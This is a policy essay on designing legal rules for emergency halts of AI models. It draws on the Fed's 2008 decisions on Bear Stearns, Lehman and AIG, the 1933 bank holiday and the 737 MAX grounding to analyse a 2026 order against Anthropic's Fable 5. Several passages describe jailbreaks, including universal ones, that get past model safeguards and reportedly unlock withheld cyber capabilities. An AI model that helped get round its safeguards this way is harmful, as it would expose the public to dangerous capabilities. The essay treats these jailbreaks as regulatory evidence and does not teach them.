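Suppose officials halt 20 models, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous. On average, one halt prevents $10 billion of damage and the other 19 are mistakes that cost $198 million each in compensation, or about $3.8 billion in total. The policy is worthwhile even counting the full $360 million cost of each mistake, which comes to $6.8 billion. Compensation only moves part of that cost from developers to taxpayers. But if the agency had to pay the $3.8 billion from its own budget, it would have to cut staff to cover the mistaken halts, and it would get no credit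 for the disaster it prevented.

The money should therefore come from outside the agency. The US Treasury already has a permanent fund that pays most court judgments against the government, and Congress could use it to pay compensation for halts. That would remove most of the deterrent to ordering a halt, but it would also remove most of the Secretary's incentive to be careful, because the department would not pay for a careless one. Congress could restore some of that incentive by charging the Commerce Department 5% of a payment, or $9.9 million in this example, whenever GAO found that the Secretary had skipped a required step, and charging nothing for an honest mistake made on good evidence.

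Full compensation could also make developers careless, because a company that loses nothing from a halt has less reason to test a model before release or to repair it quickly. The US Department of Agriculture faces a similar problem with bird flu. It pays farmers for poultry it orders them to destroy, but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early gets more. An AI law could likewise set compensation at 90% of the loss for a developer that reported the suspected danger itself, 60% for one that did not, and zero for one that hid test results.

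The payment would also need to be quick and automatic. Starr waited more than three years for a ruling, and a small developer might not survive that long without income. A developer may be afraid to sue the official who will judge its next model. Congress could require a first payment of, say, half the estimated loss within 60 days of a finding that the halt was mistaken. A court would decide the rest only if the two sides disagreed.

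## Selective treatment: Bear Stearns, Lehman, AIG and the halting of one model

The Fed helped to protect the creditors of Bear Stearns, an investment bank. Six months later, Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, could not get a government loan and failed. The next day, the Fed approved a loan to AIG, whose shareholders thought the government charged too much for it. Officials can defend each decision separately, but investors who compared the three could not tell which firm the government would save next. An overseer who halts one AI model while similar models stay on sale risks causing the same confusion.

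### Three decisions in six months

| Firm | What the Fed did in 2008 | Officials' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | In March, it financed $30 billion of the firm's assets so that JPMorgan would buy the rest | A strong buyer was willing, and the assets would probably cover the loan |
| Lehman Brothers | On 15 September, it let the parent company go bankrupt | There was no buyer, and Lehman had too little collateral |
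| AIG | On 16 September, it approved a loan of up to $85 billion | AIG's businesses were valuable enough to secure the loan |

Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed at the time, writes in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis* (2019) that officials asked whether each firm's property could secure a loan large enough to keep it alive. They thought AIG's could, but that Bear Stearns and Lehman were too weak and each needed a buyer. JPMorgan agreed to guarantee Bear Stearns' debts, which saved Bear's creditors. Barclays nearly bought Lehman, but British regulators insisted on a shareholder vote that would have taken a month or two. Barclays asked the Fed to guarantee Lehman's trades in the meantime, but the Fed's lawyers said it had no power to do so.

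### Did Lehman have the collateral?

When Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, first explained the decision to Congress on 23 September, he said that investors had known about Lehman's troubles for some time and could have protected themselves. He did not mention collateral. Two weeks later he said that Lehman had lacked the collateral for a legal loan. In 2010 he told a commission of inquiry that the Fed could have saved Lehman only by "breaking the law", and that he regretted his earlier testimony.

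In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, the economist Laurence Ball (2016) reviewed the records of that inquiry and of Lehman's bankruptcy. He found no sign that officials had examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate before they let it fail, or that legal limits had prevented a rescue. The commission later asked Bernanke by how many dollars Lehman's collateral had fallen short, and he did not answer.

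Ball also calculated Lehman's equity himself. Lehman reported about $600 billion of assets and $572 billion of debts, which left $28 billion of equity. Other financial firms thought it had overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put its equity between −$2 billion and $13 billion, close to the line between solvent and insolvent.

In the worst possible run, Lehman would have had to repay everything it owed except $115 billion of long-term debt. It would have needed to borrow $455 billion, with about $570 billion of assets to pledge. But Ball thinks $88 billion would have been enough to keep it open for weeks or months. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed already accepted as collateral at the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, its overnight lending programme for bond dealers.

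Geithner replies that the assets were worth much less than Lehman claimed. Bankers who examined them that weekend thought Lehman had overvalued $58 billion of real estate by nearly half. He admits they had a reason to exaggerate, since the Fed might have asked them to bear the losses. He also thinks a loan would only have paid off the creditors who were leaving while the business deteriorated.

Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* treats solvency as the main issue, arguing that a central bank that lends to insolvent firms makes every borrower look insolvent. It doubts Ball's equity figures because Lehman had shown its books to investors around the world without finding a rescuer, and it cites William Cline and Joseph Gagnon's estimate that Lehman's net worth was between −$100 billion and −$200 billion. In *Lehman Died, Bagehot Lives*, Cline and Gagnon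 add that the rescued firms were arguably solvent, so officials followed Bagehot's principles, at least in hindsight.

If Lehman's net worth was −$100 billion, its assets were worth about $470 billion, barely more than the $455 billion it would have needed in Ball's worst case. At −$200 billion, its assets would have fallen $85 billion short. An $88 billion loan might still have been safe for the Fed, but it could have paid the creditors who ran at the expense of those who stayed, like the loan to the insolvent bank in the earlier invented example.

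Ball's legal argument is stronger than his critics'. The law did not then require a borrower to be solvent, and the Fed has never produced figures for the shortfall. He also points out that the Fed took more risk with AIG, whose collateral included private insurance companies that nobody could value with confidence. His critics have a stronger case when they doubt that a loan would have saved Lehman for long. So refusing the loan may have been defensible even if the official reason was wrong. Giving the wrong reason still does harm, because other firms and their creditors use it to predict what the government will do.

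Ball thinks the real reasons for not rescuing Lehman were political opposition to bailouts and a failure to foresee the damage. He concludes that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson effectively made the decision, although the law gave that power to the Fed. Paulson had ruled out helping Lehman because, in his words, "I can't be Mr. Bailout."

### What uneven treatment costs

Suppose a fund can earn an extra $1 million by lending $100 million to an investment bank instead of the government. It sees a 10% chance that the bank will get into trouble, in which case it would lose half its money unless the government rescued the bank. If the fund is 90% sure of a rescue, its expected loss is $0.5 million, so it lends. If another bank's unexpected bankruptcy lowers that confidence to 50%, the expected loss rises to $2.5 million and the fund withdraws, even though nothing about the bank it lent to has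 changed. Similar banks can lose their funding in the same way.

Geithner says officials knew in March that helping Bear Stearns might give "false comfort" to the creditors of other investment banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that inconsistent treatment of the big firms "increased uncertainty and panic in the market". The inconsistency was probably not the main cause. *Money and Banking* cites an estimate that the American financial system was already short of more than $900 billion in capital that July, so another failure might have set off the panic anyway.

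Uneven treatment also helps competitors. Barclays acquired most of Lehman's New York dealer within days of the bankruptcy, without taking on the whole firm. Lehman's rivals Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley survived with large loans from the Fed. Paulson had been chief executive of Goldman Sachs until 2006, which was bound to make people suspect favouritism. Ball does not accuse him of it, but without a convincing written reason for treating the firms differently, officials could do little to dispel the suspicion.

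### An open programme with terms for one firm

Since 2010, Section 13(3) has required lending programmes to have broad-based eligibility, which addresses much of this problem. A firm can read a programme's terms before it needs money, and an official who wants to help a favoured firm must offer the same help to its rivals.

The Primary Dealer Credit Facility was already open to a class of firms in 2008, but the Fed restricted Lehman's use of it. The Fed refused to let Lehman's London dealer borrow, and it let the New York dealer pledge only assets that had been on its own books on Friday 12 September. Lehman therefore could not gather collateral from its other companies to fund both dealers. On 21 September, the Fed began giving the London dealers of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch the access it had refused Lehman's.

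There may have been good reasons for the restrictions. The Friday rule would have stopped Lehman from moving its worst assets into the New York dealer, and conditions were much worse by 21 September. But Ball found no clear official rationale for the rule.

Eighteen firms used the facility, so counting eligible borrowers would not have revealed the problem. An equal-treatment rule therefore has to cover the terms of lending as well as who can borrow. If the Fed had been required to publish any restriction on a single borrower and the reason for it, it would have had to explain within a week why it was dropping the London restriction for Lehman's rivals.

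### Did rival models have the same weakness?

In June 2026 the government named only Anthropic's models, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5 was unusual. Anthropic tested other models only for what Amazon's researchers had obtained, while officials were concerned about what else Fable 5 might do once someone got past its safeguards.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a good reason for the officials' concern. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was too dangerous to release. If the safeguards on Fable 5 failed, the public might get the capabilities Anthropic had withheld. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Fable 5's full cyber abilities. If so, it hardly matters that weaker models could match the few examples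 in Amazon's report. Anthropic denied that anyone had shown it such a workaround.

The best evidence for Anthropic comes from independent tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had both companies' models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, in three. A difference of one run could easily be due to chance. The Decoder notes that the simulated network had no active defences, so neither result shows that a model could break into a well-defended company.

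GPT-5.5's safeguards could also be broken. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of forbidden request. The institute also found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

These tests don't fully settle the matter, because Mythos 5 was newer than the version in the British comparison. An official could honestly have believed on 12 June that no rival on sale was as capable. That belief became harder to defend on 22 June, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. The updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 (Axios, *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026). Anthropic's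 models were still under the export controls at the time.

Officials also had reasons unrelated to capability for singling out Anthropic. According to DigitalToday, relaying The Information, one official said the order followed from the company's refusal to fix the flaw and that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other companies. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic denied refusing a fix and said officials had not raised Chinese access in those conversations. David Sacks denied that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had played any part. But Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order, and the warning had come from Amazon, which CEPA describes as both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor.

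The government later asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 too, which somewhat supports its case. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability and that this was now happening with all "models of that caliber". But OpenAI only had to delay a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

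Security Affairs reports that security teams fell back on older Claude models or switched to GPT-5.5, so a rival gained business from the order. Developers also had to guess what would trigger another order. Experts told Axios that companies might remove the capabilities defenders use to find flaws in their own systems. Foreign buyers had a similar worry. A former Trump adviser told Axios that the government had shown it would take America's best models away from them "arbitrarily and abruptly".

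### Three rules for similar models

Broad-based eligibility can't simply carry over to halts. Opening a lending programme to five extra firms costs them nothing, but extending a halt to five extra models takes all five off the market. A law could require equal treatment in at least three other ways:

- **Halt them all.** The overseer halts every model with the dangerous capability.
- **Test them all.** The overseer halts the reported model at once, publishes the test, and applies it to every comparable model by a deadline.
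- **Give reasons.** The overseer halts the reported model and explains in writing why similar models may stay on sale.

Suppose an overseer learns that model A helps attackers write dangerous software. Five rivals sell comparable models. Only two of these models have the same weakness, but nobody knows which two. One team can test a model in two days, so the results arrive after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days, an average wait of six days. As in the earlier example, halting a harmless model costs $20 million a day.

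| Rule | Dangerous rivals stay on sale for | Harmless rivals are halted for | Cost of halting harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt all six until each passes | No time | 18 model-days | $360 million |
| Halt A and test the rest within 10 days | 12 model-days | No time | None |
| Halt A and give written reasons | Until someone disproves the reasons | No time | None |

Halting all six is the safest choice if an attack could come within days. The cost would probably exceed $360 million, because customers could not switch to another model, and hospitals and banks might lose the tools they use to defend their networks. An official might also hesitate to shut down a whole industry because of one report, and halt nothing. The overseer could avoid the cost of halting all six by testing every model before halting any, but model A would then stay on sale for ten more days.

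The deadline rule stops the known danger immediately and spares the harmless models, but attackers can move to the two dangerous rivals while those models await testing. Having five teams test at the same time would help a great deal, because every result would arrive after two days. Halting all six models would then cost $120 million, and under the deadline rule the dangerous rivals would stay on sale for only four model-days.

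Written reasons take an afternoon and need no new tests, so they cause no delay. They are also the easiest to fake, because an official can write that a rival model has "stronger safeguards" without checking. The rival model may then stay on sale with the weakness for months.

### Designing a test that isn't aimed at one company

CNAS proposes something close to the deadline rule. Government testers would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it on models from across the industry, and match the response to its severity. The proposal lacks a deadline and a requirement that two models with the same test result get the same response, so Congress would have to add both.

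Testers should spend the same effort on each model, say 40 hours, and compare the most dangerous help they obtain. Trying the same prompt on every model would be unfair, because a jailbreak tuned to get past Anthropic's classifiers might fail on a rival's model even if a different prompt would easily get past its safeguards.

The test should also ignore whether the user needed a jailbreak to get that help. Anthropic said that other public models found the flaws in Amazon's report without any bypass. If a jailbreak alone could trigger a halt, the law would punish developers with strict safeguards, even when the jailbreak exposed only harmless work, and could spare developers whose safeguards were too loose to need bypassing.

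An official can also choose a threshold to suit the target, as the Fed's Friday rule affected one borrower. On the CyberGym scores, a limit of 85% would have caught OpenAI's model but not Anthropic's, and a limit of 83% would have caught both. The overseer should therefore publish the threshold before seeing any results and keep only the tasks secret, as in the earlier example with 200 hacking tasks.

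### The June order under each rule

If the law had required Howard Lutnick to halt every model with the capability, he would have had to define that capability. If he meant the ability to find the flaws in Amazon's report, he would have had to halt GPT-5.5 and several older Claude models too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no company can prevent every jailbreak. If he meant the full abilities of Mythos 5, he might have had grounds to halt Fable 5 alone, but he would have needed a test showing that the jailbreak gave users access to those abilities.

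Under a ten-day deadline, Lutnick could still have acted on 12 June, and the results for rival models would have been due on 22 June, the day OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. That deadline seems feasible given how fast the British institute worked. The results could have helped either side. If Fable 5 had given attackers much more help than GPT-5.5, the government would have had strong evidence for treating the two models differently.

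A duty to give reasons would have made Lutnick choose among the explanations officials offered. A suspected Chinese intrusion would justify controls on Mythos 5, but not obviously the withdrawal of Fable 5 from Americans. A developer's refusal to repair a dangerous flaw is a fair reason to treat it more harshly than its rivals, provided officials asked them to repair theirs. An auditor could have checked the record of calls to see whether officials had asked.

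Under the best arrangement, the overseer would halt the reported model immediately, send Congress written reasons within three days for sparing similar models, and test those models within ten days. Missing the deadline should not put the halted model back on sale, because the delay would not make it any safer. But if a judge had to approve any halt longer than seven days, even a single team would have results for three rivals by then, and the judge could ask why any rival with the same result was still on sale.

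The FRONTIER Act gives a developer less recourse against selective treatment. American courts generally expect an agency to explain why it treats similar cases differently, and a developer could challenge a final order for lacking that explanation. It could not bring that challenge against a provisional order that ended before a final order was issued, even if its competitors had spent those weeks selling the same capability to its customers.

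## Why a loan and a halt are different kinds of power

Like equal treatment, several other central bank controls work differently when the power harms its target. They guard against only one of the two mistakes an AI overseer can make.

### A loan is accepted and a halt is imposed

A bank asks for an emergency loan and can turn it down. Even AIG's directors voted on the terms of theirs. A bank that wants the money has a reason to open its books, and a high interest rate deters banks that could manage without it. A halt has no similar way to sort developers, and a developer that expects to be halted may show officials less. This is a serious loss because the developer usually knows the most about the model. Anthropic said that its own staff, outside firms and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Lutnick's letter then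 forced Anthropic to withdraw the model, which it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

Mistakes in using the two powers also harm different people. If a borrower defaults, the loss appears in the central bank's accounts and the public bears it. If an overseer halts a model by mistake, the developer and its customers bear the loss, and none of it appears in the overseer's accounts unless Congress provides for compensation. If the overseer wrongly leaves a dangerous model on sale, the victims may be people who never used it.

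These differences affect who goes to court. Borrowers seldom sue over money they wanted, and outsiders struggle to show that a loan injured them, so legislators and auditors do most of the reviewing. A halted developer has an obvious injury and can usually afford lawyers, so courts could do more to check halts than they have done to check loans. But they would mostly check wrongful halts rather than failures to halt. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so someone who thinks the Secretary should have halted a model would probably have no case. An official who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to halt too little.

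Both powers exist mainly to protect third parties. A central bank lends to one bank partly to protect depositors at other banks, and an overseer halts a model to protect the public. Their side effects differ more. A rescue may encourage other bankers to take risks in later years, whereas a halt hurts the model's customers the same day, including security teams that use it for defence.

### Which mistakes come to light

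After the 2008 crisis, the Fed could show that borrowers had repaid its emergency loans with interest. Repayment settles how much money the public lost, though it doesn't prove that a loan was necessary. There is no such figure for a halt. If the overseer stops a model in time, no disaster follows, whether the model was dangerous or harmless. Tests on a sealed copy can establish what the model could do, but not whether anyone would have used it for an attack.

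Loans and halts are more alike in how easily they can be reversed. A borrower can repay a loan, and an overseer can lift a halt in minutes, although the developer never gets the lost weeks back. Failing to act is harder to reverse in both fields. Nobody could restore Lehman after its bankruptcy, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them.

Lawmakers have nevertheless treated excessive lending as the main danger. Congress's 2010 changes to Section 13(3) all made lending harder or exposed it to more scrutiny, and none required the Fed to explain a refusal to lend. This bias is reasonable for loans, because troubled firms and their creditors press hard for help. If Congress copied the same controls for AI, the Secretary would have to defend every halt but never a decision to leave a model alone. Review therefore has to check for failures to halt dangerous models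 as well as unnecessary halts.

### How long a halt is worth its cost

A simple model shows how the two mistakes weigh against each other. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss that a halt would avert if it is, and C the daily cost of a wrongful halt. On average, a halt is worth its cost as long as

p × L > (1 − p) × C × days

Suppose p is 2%, L is $5 billion and C is $30 million. The left side is $100 million. The right side grows by $29.4 million a day and reaches $100 million after about 3.4 days. A halt that lasts longer without new evidence costs more than it can be expected to save. The table gives the limit in days for other values of p and L, with C still at $30 million.

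| Chance that the danger is real | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $5 billion | Loss of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 2% | 0.7 | 3.4 | 34 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 19 | 185 |
| 50% | 33 | 167 | 1,667 |

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last 45 days. On these figures, a 45-day order is worth its cost only if the chance of danger is above 57% when the potential loss is $1 billion, the bill's minimum for property damage, or above 21% when it is $5 billion.

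The model depends on several assumptions:

- **The halt works.** L counts only the damage that would happen before the developer could repair a model that stayed on sale, and the halt prevents all of it. If someone has already stolen the weights, L may be close to zero.
- **The daily cost stays the same.** In practice it may rise as customers leave for good.
- **A justified halt costs nothing.** The developer would have had to withdraw a truly dangerous model anyway.
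- **Deaths have a price.** US transport officials value a prevented death at about $14 million, which makes 51 deaths worth roughly $700 million. Many people would put the figure for a mass killing much higher.

The least reliable input is p, the probability of danger. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% danger from a 10% one on the first evening, yet for a loss of $5 billion, raising p from 1% to 10% extends the limit from less than two days to almost three weeks. The model isn't enough to set a deadline, but it can be used to require the overseer to write down an estimate for auditors to check.

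It also shows why early testing is valuable. Suppose a quick test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and the overseer initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 2%. If the test flags the model, that chance rises to 8.4%, and halting it for another 15 days is worth the cost. If the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls to about 0.25%, and the overseer should lift the halt within about ten hours. The money already lost makes no difference to either decision.

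The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires outside auditors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to make such a comparison.

### The bank holiday of March 1933

Governments have often stopped private businesses in an emergency, and the largest American example covered every bank in the country. After a month of bank runs, Franklin Roosevelt became President on Saturday 4 March 1933. At 1 a.m. on Monday he ordered all banks to stop doing business. He could act that fast because Treasury and Fed officials had already drafted such an order for his predecessor, according to Federal Reserve History's *Bank Holiday of 1933*. In *Proclamation 2039*, Roosevelt (1933) blamed "heavy and unwarranted withdrawals of gold and currency" and offered depositors "a period of respite".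 The closure was to last through Thursday 9 March, the day Congress would meet.

Roosevelt closed the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 wartime law, although the country was at peace. On 9 March Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, whose first title retroactively confirmed his authority (Financial History, 2023). The same day he extended the closure in a second proclamation, *Continuing in Force the Bank Holiday Proclamation of March 6, 1933*, which cited the new Act. Officials let banks they considered sound reopen in stages from 13 March, and depositors queued to put their money back.

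Roosevelt, like Lutnick in 2026, stretched a law that Congress had written for another purpose. But he set an end date, which Lutnick did not, and that made Congress decide within four days. The House passed the bill after only about forty minutes of debate, and most members had no copy to read. The vote still gave Roosevelt's doubtful order a firm legal basis, which the June 2026 order never got.

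Congress might not act as quickly over one AI model as it did over the bank closures of 1933. Every member then represented people who couldn't reach their savings, whereas a halt on a single company's product could lapse before most members took an interest. That is another reason to have a judge decide by a deadline whether to extend a halt.

### Seizing a failing bank

American officials close individual banks far more often than they close every bank at once. The state or federal agency that chartered a bank can shut it without a hearing and usually hands it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank the day after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion. In a 1947 case about a savings association, the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize an institution before holding a hearing, partly because a bank can't keep its depositors' confidence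 while officials investigate it in public.

The bank then has 30 days to ask a federal judge to remove the receiver, the official who has taken over its assets. The Corporation often sells a failed bank within days, and the short limit protects the buyer. Few banks win these cases, and one that does may win after there is nothing left to return. In 1990 a federal judge in Kansas ordered officials to give up control of Franklin Savings, which they had seized that February, but an appeals court reversed the ruling the next year because the judge had not deferred to the agency's record.

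An AI law could copy the early right to sue, which Section 8 denies a developer under a provisional order. The courts' deference fits AI less well, because bank examiners can rely on capital ratios and years of inspection reports, while an AI overseer may have only one jailbreak that a competitor reported the day before.

Banking law also guards against regulators waiting too long. In the 1980s regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, which raised the final cost. Since 1991 a regulator has normally had to close a bank within 90 days once its capital falls to 2% of its assets, or record why another action would be better. If a failure causes a large enough loss to the deposit insurance fund, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) must examine whether supervisors should have acted sooner. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of either rule.

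### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator of a complicated new machine faces a problem much closer to an AI overseer's. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), soon learned that a faulty sensor had led the plane's MCAS software to push the nose down. Within eight days it issued a directive reminding pilots how to respond.

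In December FAA staff estimated that unless Boeing repaired the software, the flaw would cause more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's 30-year life. The FAA expected a repair by July 2019 and let the plane keep flying. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

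The December forecast was for a future fleet of 4,800 planes, but airlines were flying only a few hundred at the time. If the risk was proportional to the number of planes in service, the forecast implied only a few per cent chance of another crash before July. A regulator might defend a short wait on those odds, but they rested on an assumption about pilots that Boeing's own test contradicted.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on Sunday 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. On Monday the FAA told other countries that the plane was still airworthy. By Tuesday China, Britain, France and Germany had grounded it, and some FAA engineers wanted to do the same. Shepardson's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reports that one of them drafted an analysis that suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The engineer lacked detailed flight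 data and didn't finish the analysis, which never went through management review. On Tuesday evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the data provided no basis for grounding the plane.

He changed his mind on Wednesday, after wreckage and better satellite data suggested that the two crashes were alike. President Trump announced the grounding, reversing the FAA's position, according to Reints's *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (2019). AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reports that Boeing also recommended suspending the worldwide fleet, while insisting that the plane was safe. The FAA was the last major aviation regulator to act, according to AP's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023).

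Elwell's order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), had no expiry date. It allowed flights without passengers for testing, repair and storage. Anyone with a "substantial interest" had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, so either Boeing or an airline could have challenged it. Under a provisional order, a developer's customers would not have that right.

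The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* required design changes before the planes flew again, and airlines also had to retrain pilots and carry out maintenance. Under the FRONTIER Act's time limits, a halt that long would have needed a provisional order, a final order and six renewals. The renewals would have added a lot of paperwork even though the danger was real throughout, but each one would have required the FAA to explain how far the repairs had progressed.

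Boeing lost more than $20 billion, or about $32 million a day. A 25% chance of another 157 deaths comes to about $550 million at $14 million a life, while 60 days on the ground cost Boeing over $1.9 billion. A strict comparison of those figures might have kept the plane flying, but it would have been misleading, because Boeing would have faced some of the repairs and claims anyway and a third crash could have driven passengers away from the plane for years. The FAA's guidelines instead set a recommended limit on risk, and the plane's risk in the draft analysis was more than 13 times that limit. An AI law could set a similar limit, above which the overseer would halt a model whatever the cost.

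Investigators later criticised the FAA for acting too slowly. The House committee asked which senior officials had known about the December forecast, and the FAA didn't identify them. The Transportation Department's inspector general recommended in 2023 that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, according to HSToday, and the FAA agreed.

If the FAA had grounded the plane in December 2018, those 157 people would probably have lived, but nobody could have proved it. Boeing and the airlines would have known exactly how much money they had lost, and a congressional inquiry might well have asked why the FAA had overreacted to a single crash.

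### The case for keeping the central bank sequence

Supporters of the central bank model can answer that its sequence of fast action, expiry and later scrutiny doesn't depend on the act being a benefit. Officials follow that sequence because they have to decide before they know the facts, which is equally true of a halt. The ECB also used its power over emergency loans to restrict banks. Earlier halts followed much of the same sequence:

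| | Who decided, and how fast | When the measure ended | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank holiday, 1933 | The President, two days after taking office | On a fixed date after four days, then extended under a new law | Congress, on the fourth day |
| Seizure of a bank | The agency that chartered it, often within a day of a run | Usually never | A judge if the bank sues within 30 days, and an inspector general after a costly failure |
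| 737 MAX, 2019 | The FAA's acting head, three days after the second crash | After 20 months, with no date set beforehand | An appeals court if anyone affected asked within 60 days, then a House committee and the inspector general |

This answer is good on the order of the steps but less convincing on how strong each step must be. A borrower's freedom to refuse a loan is a check on a central bank. When the Fed offered to buy new bonds directly from companies in 2020, none of them used the programme, so any faults in its terms did little damage. A developer can't refuse a halt, so the expiry date and the courts have to be stronger checks.

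The central bank sequence also starts only when an official uses the power, so it doesn't cover an official who should have used it and didn't. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary to respond to an auditor's warning. Congress could follow the banking rule of 1991 and give the Secretary three days to issue an order or send the committees written reasons for declining. Under a rule like that in December 2018, a senior FAA official would have had to sign the decision to keep the 737 MAX flying.
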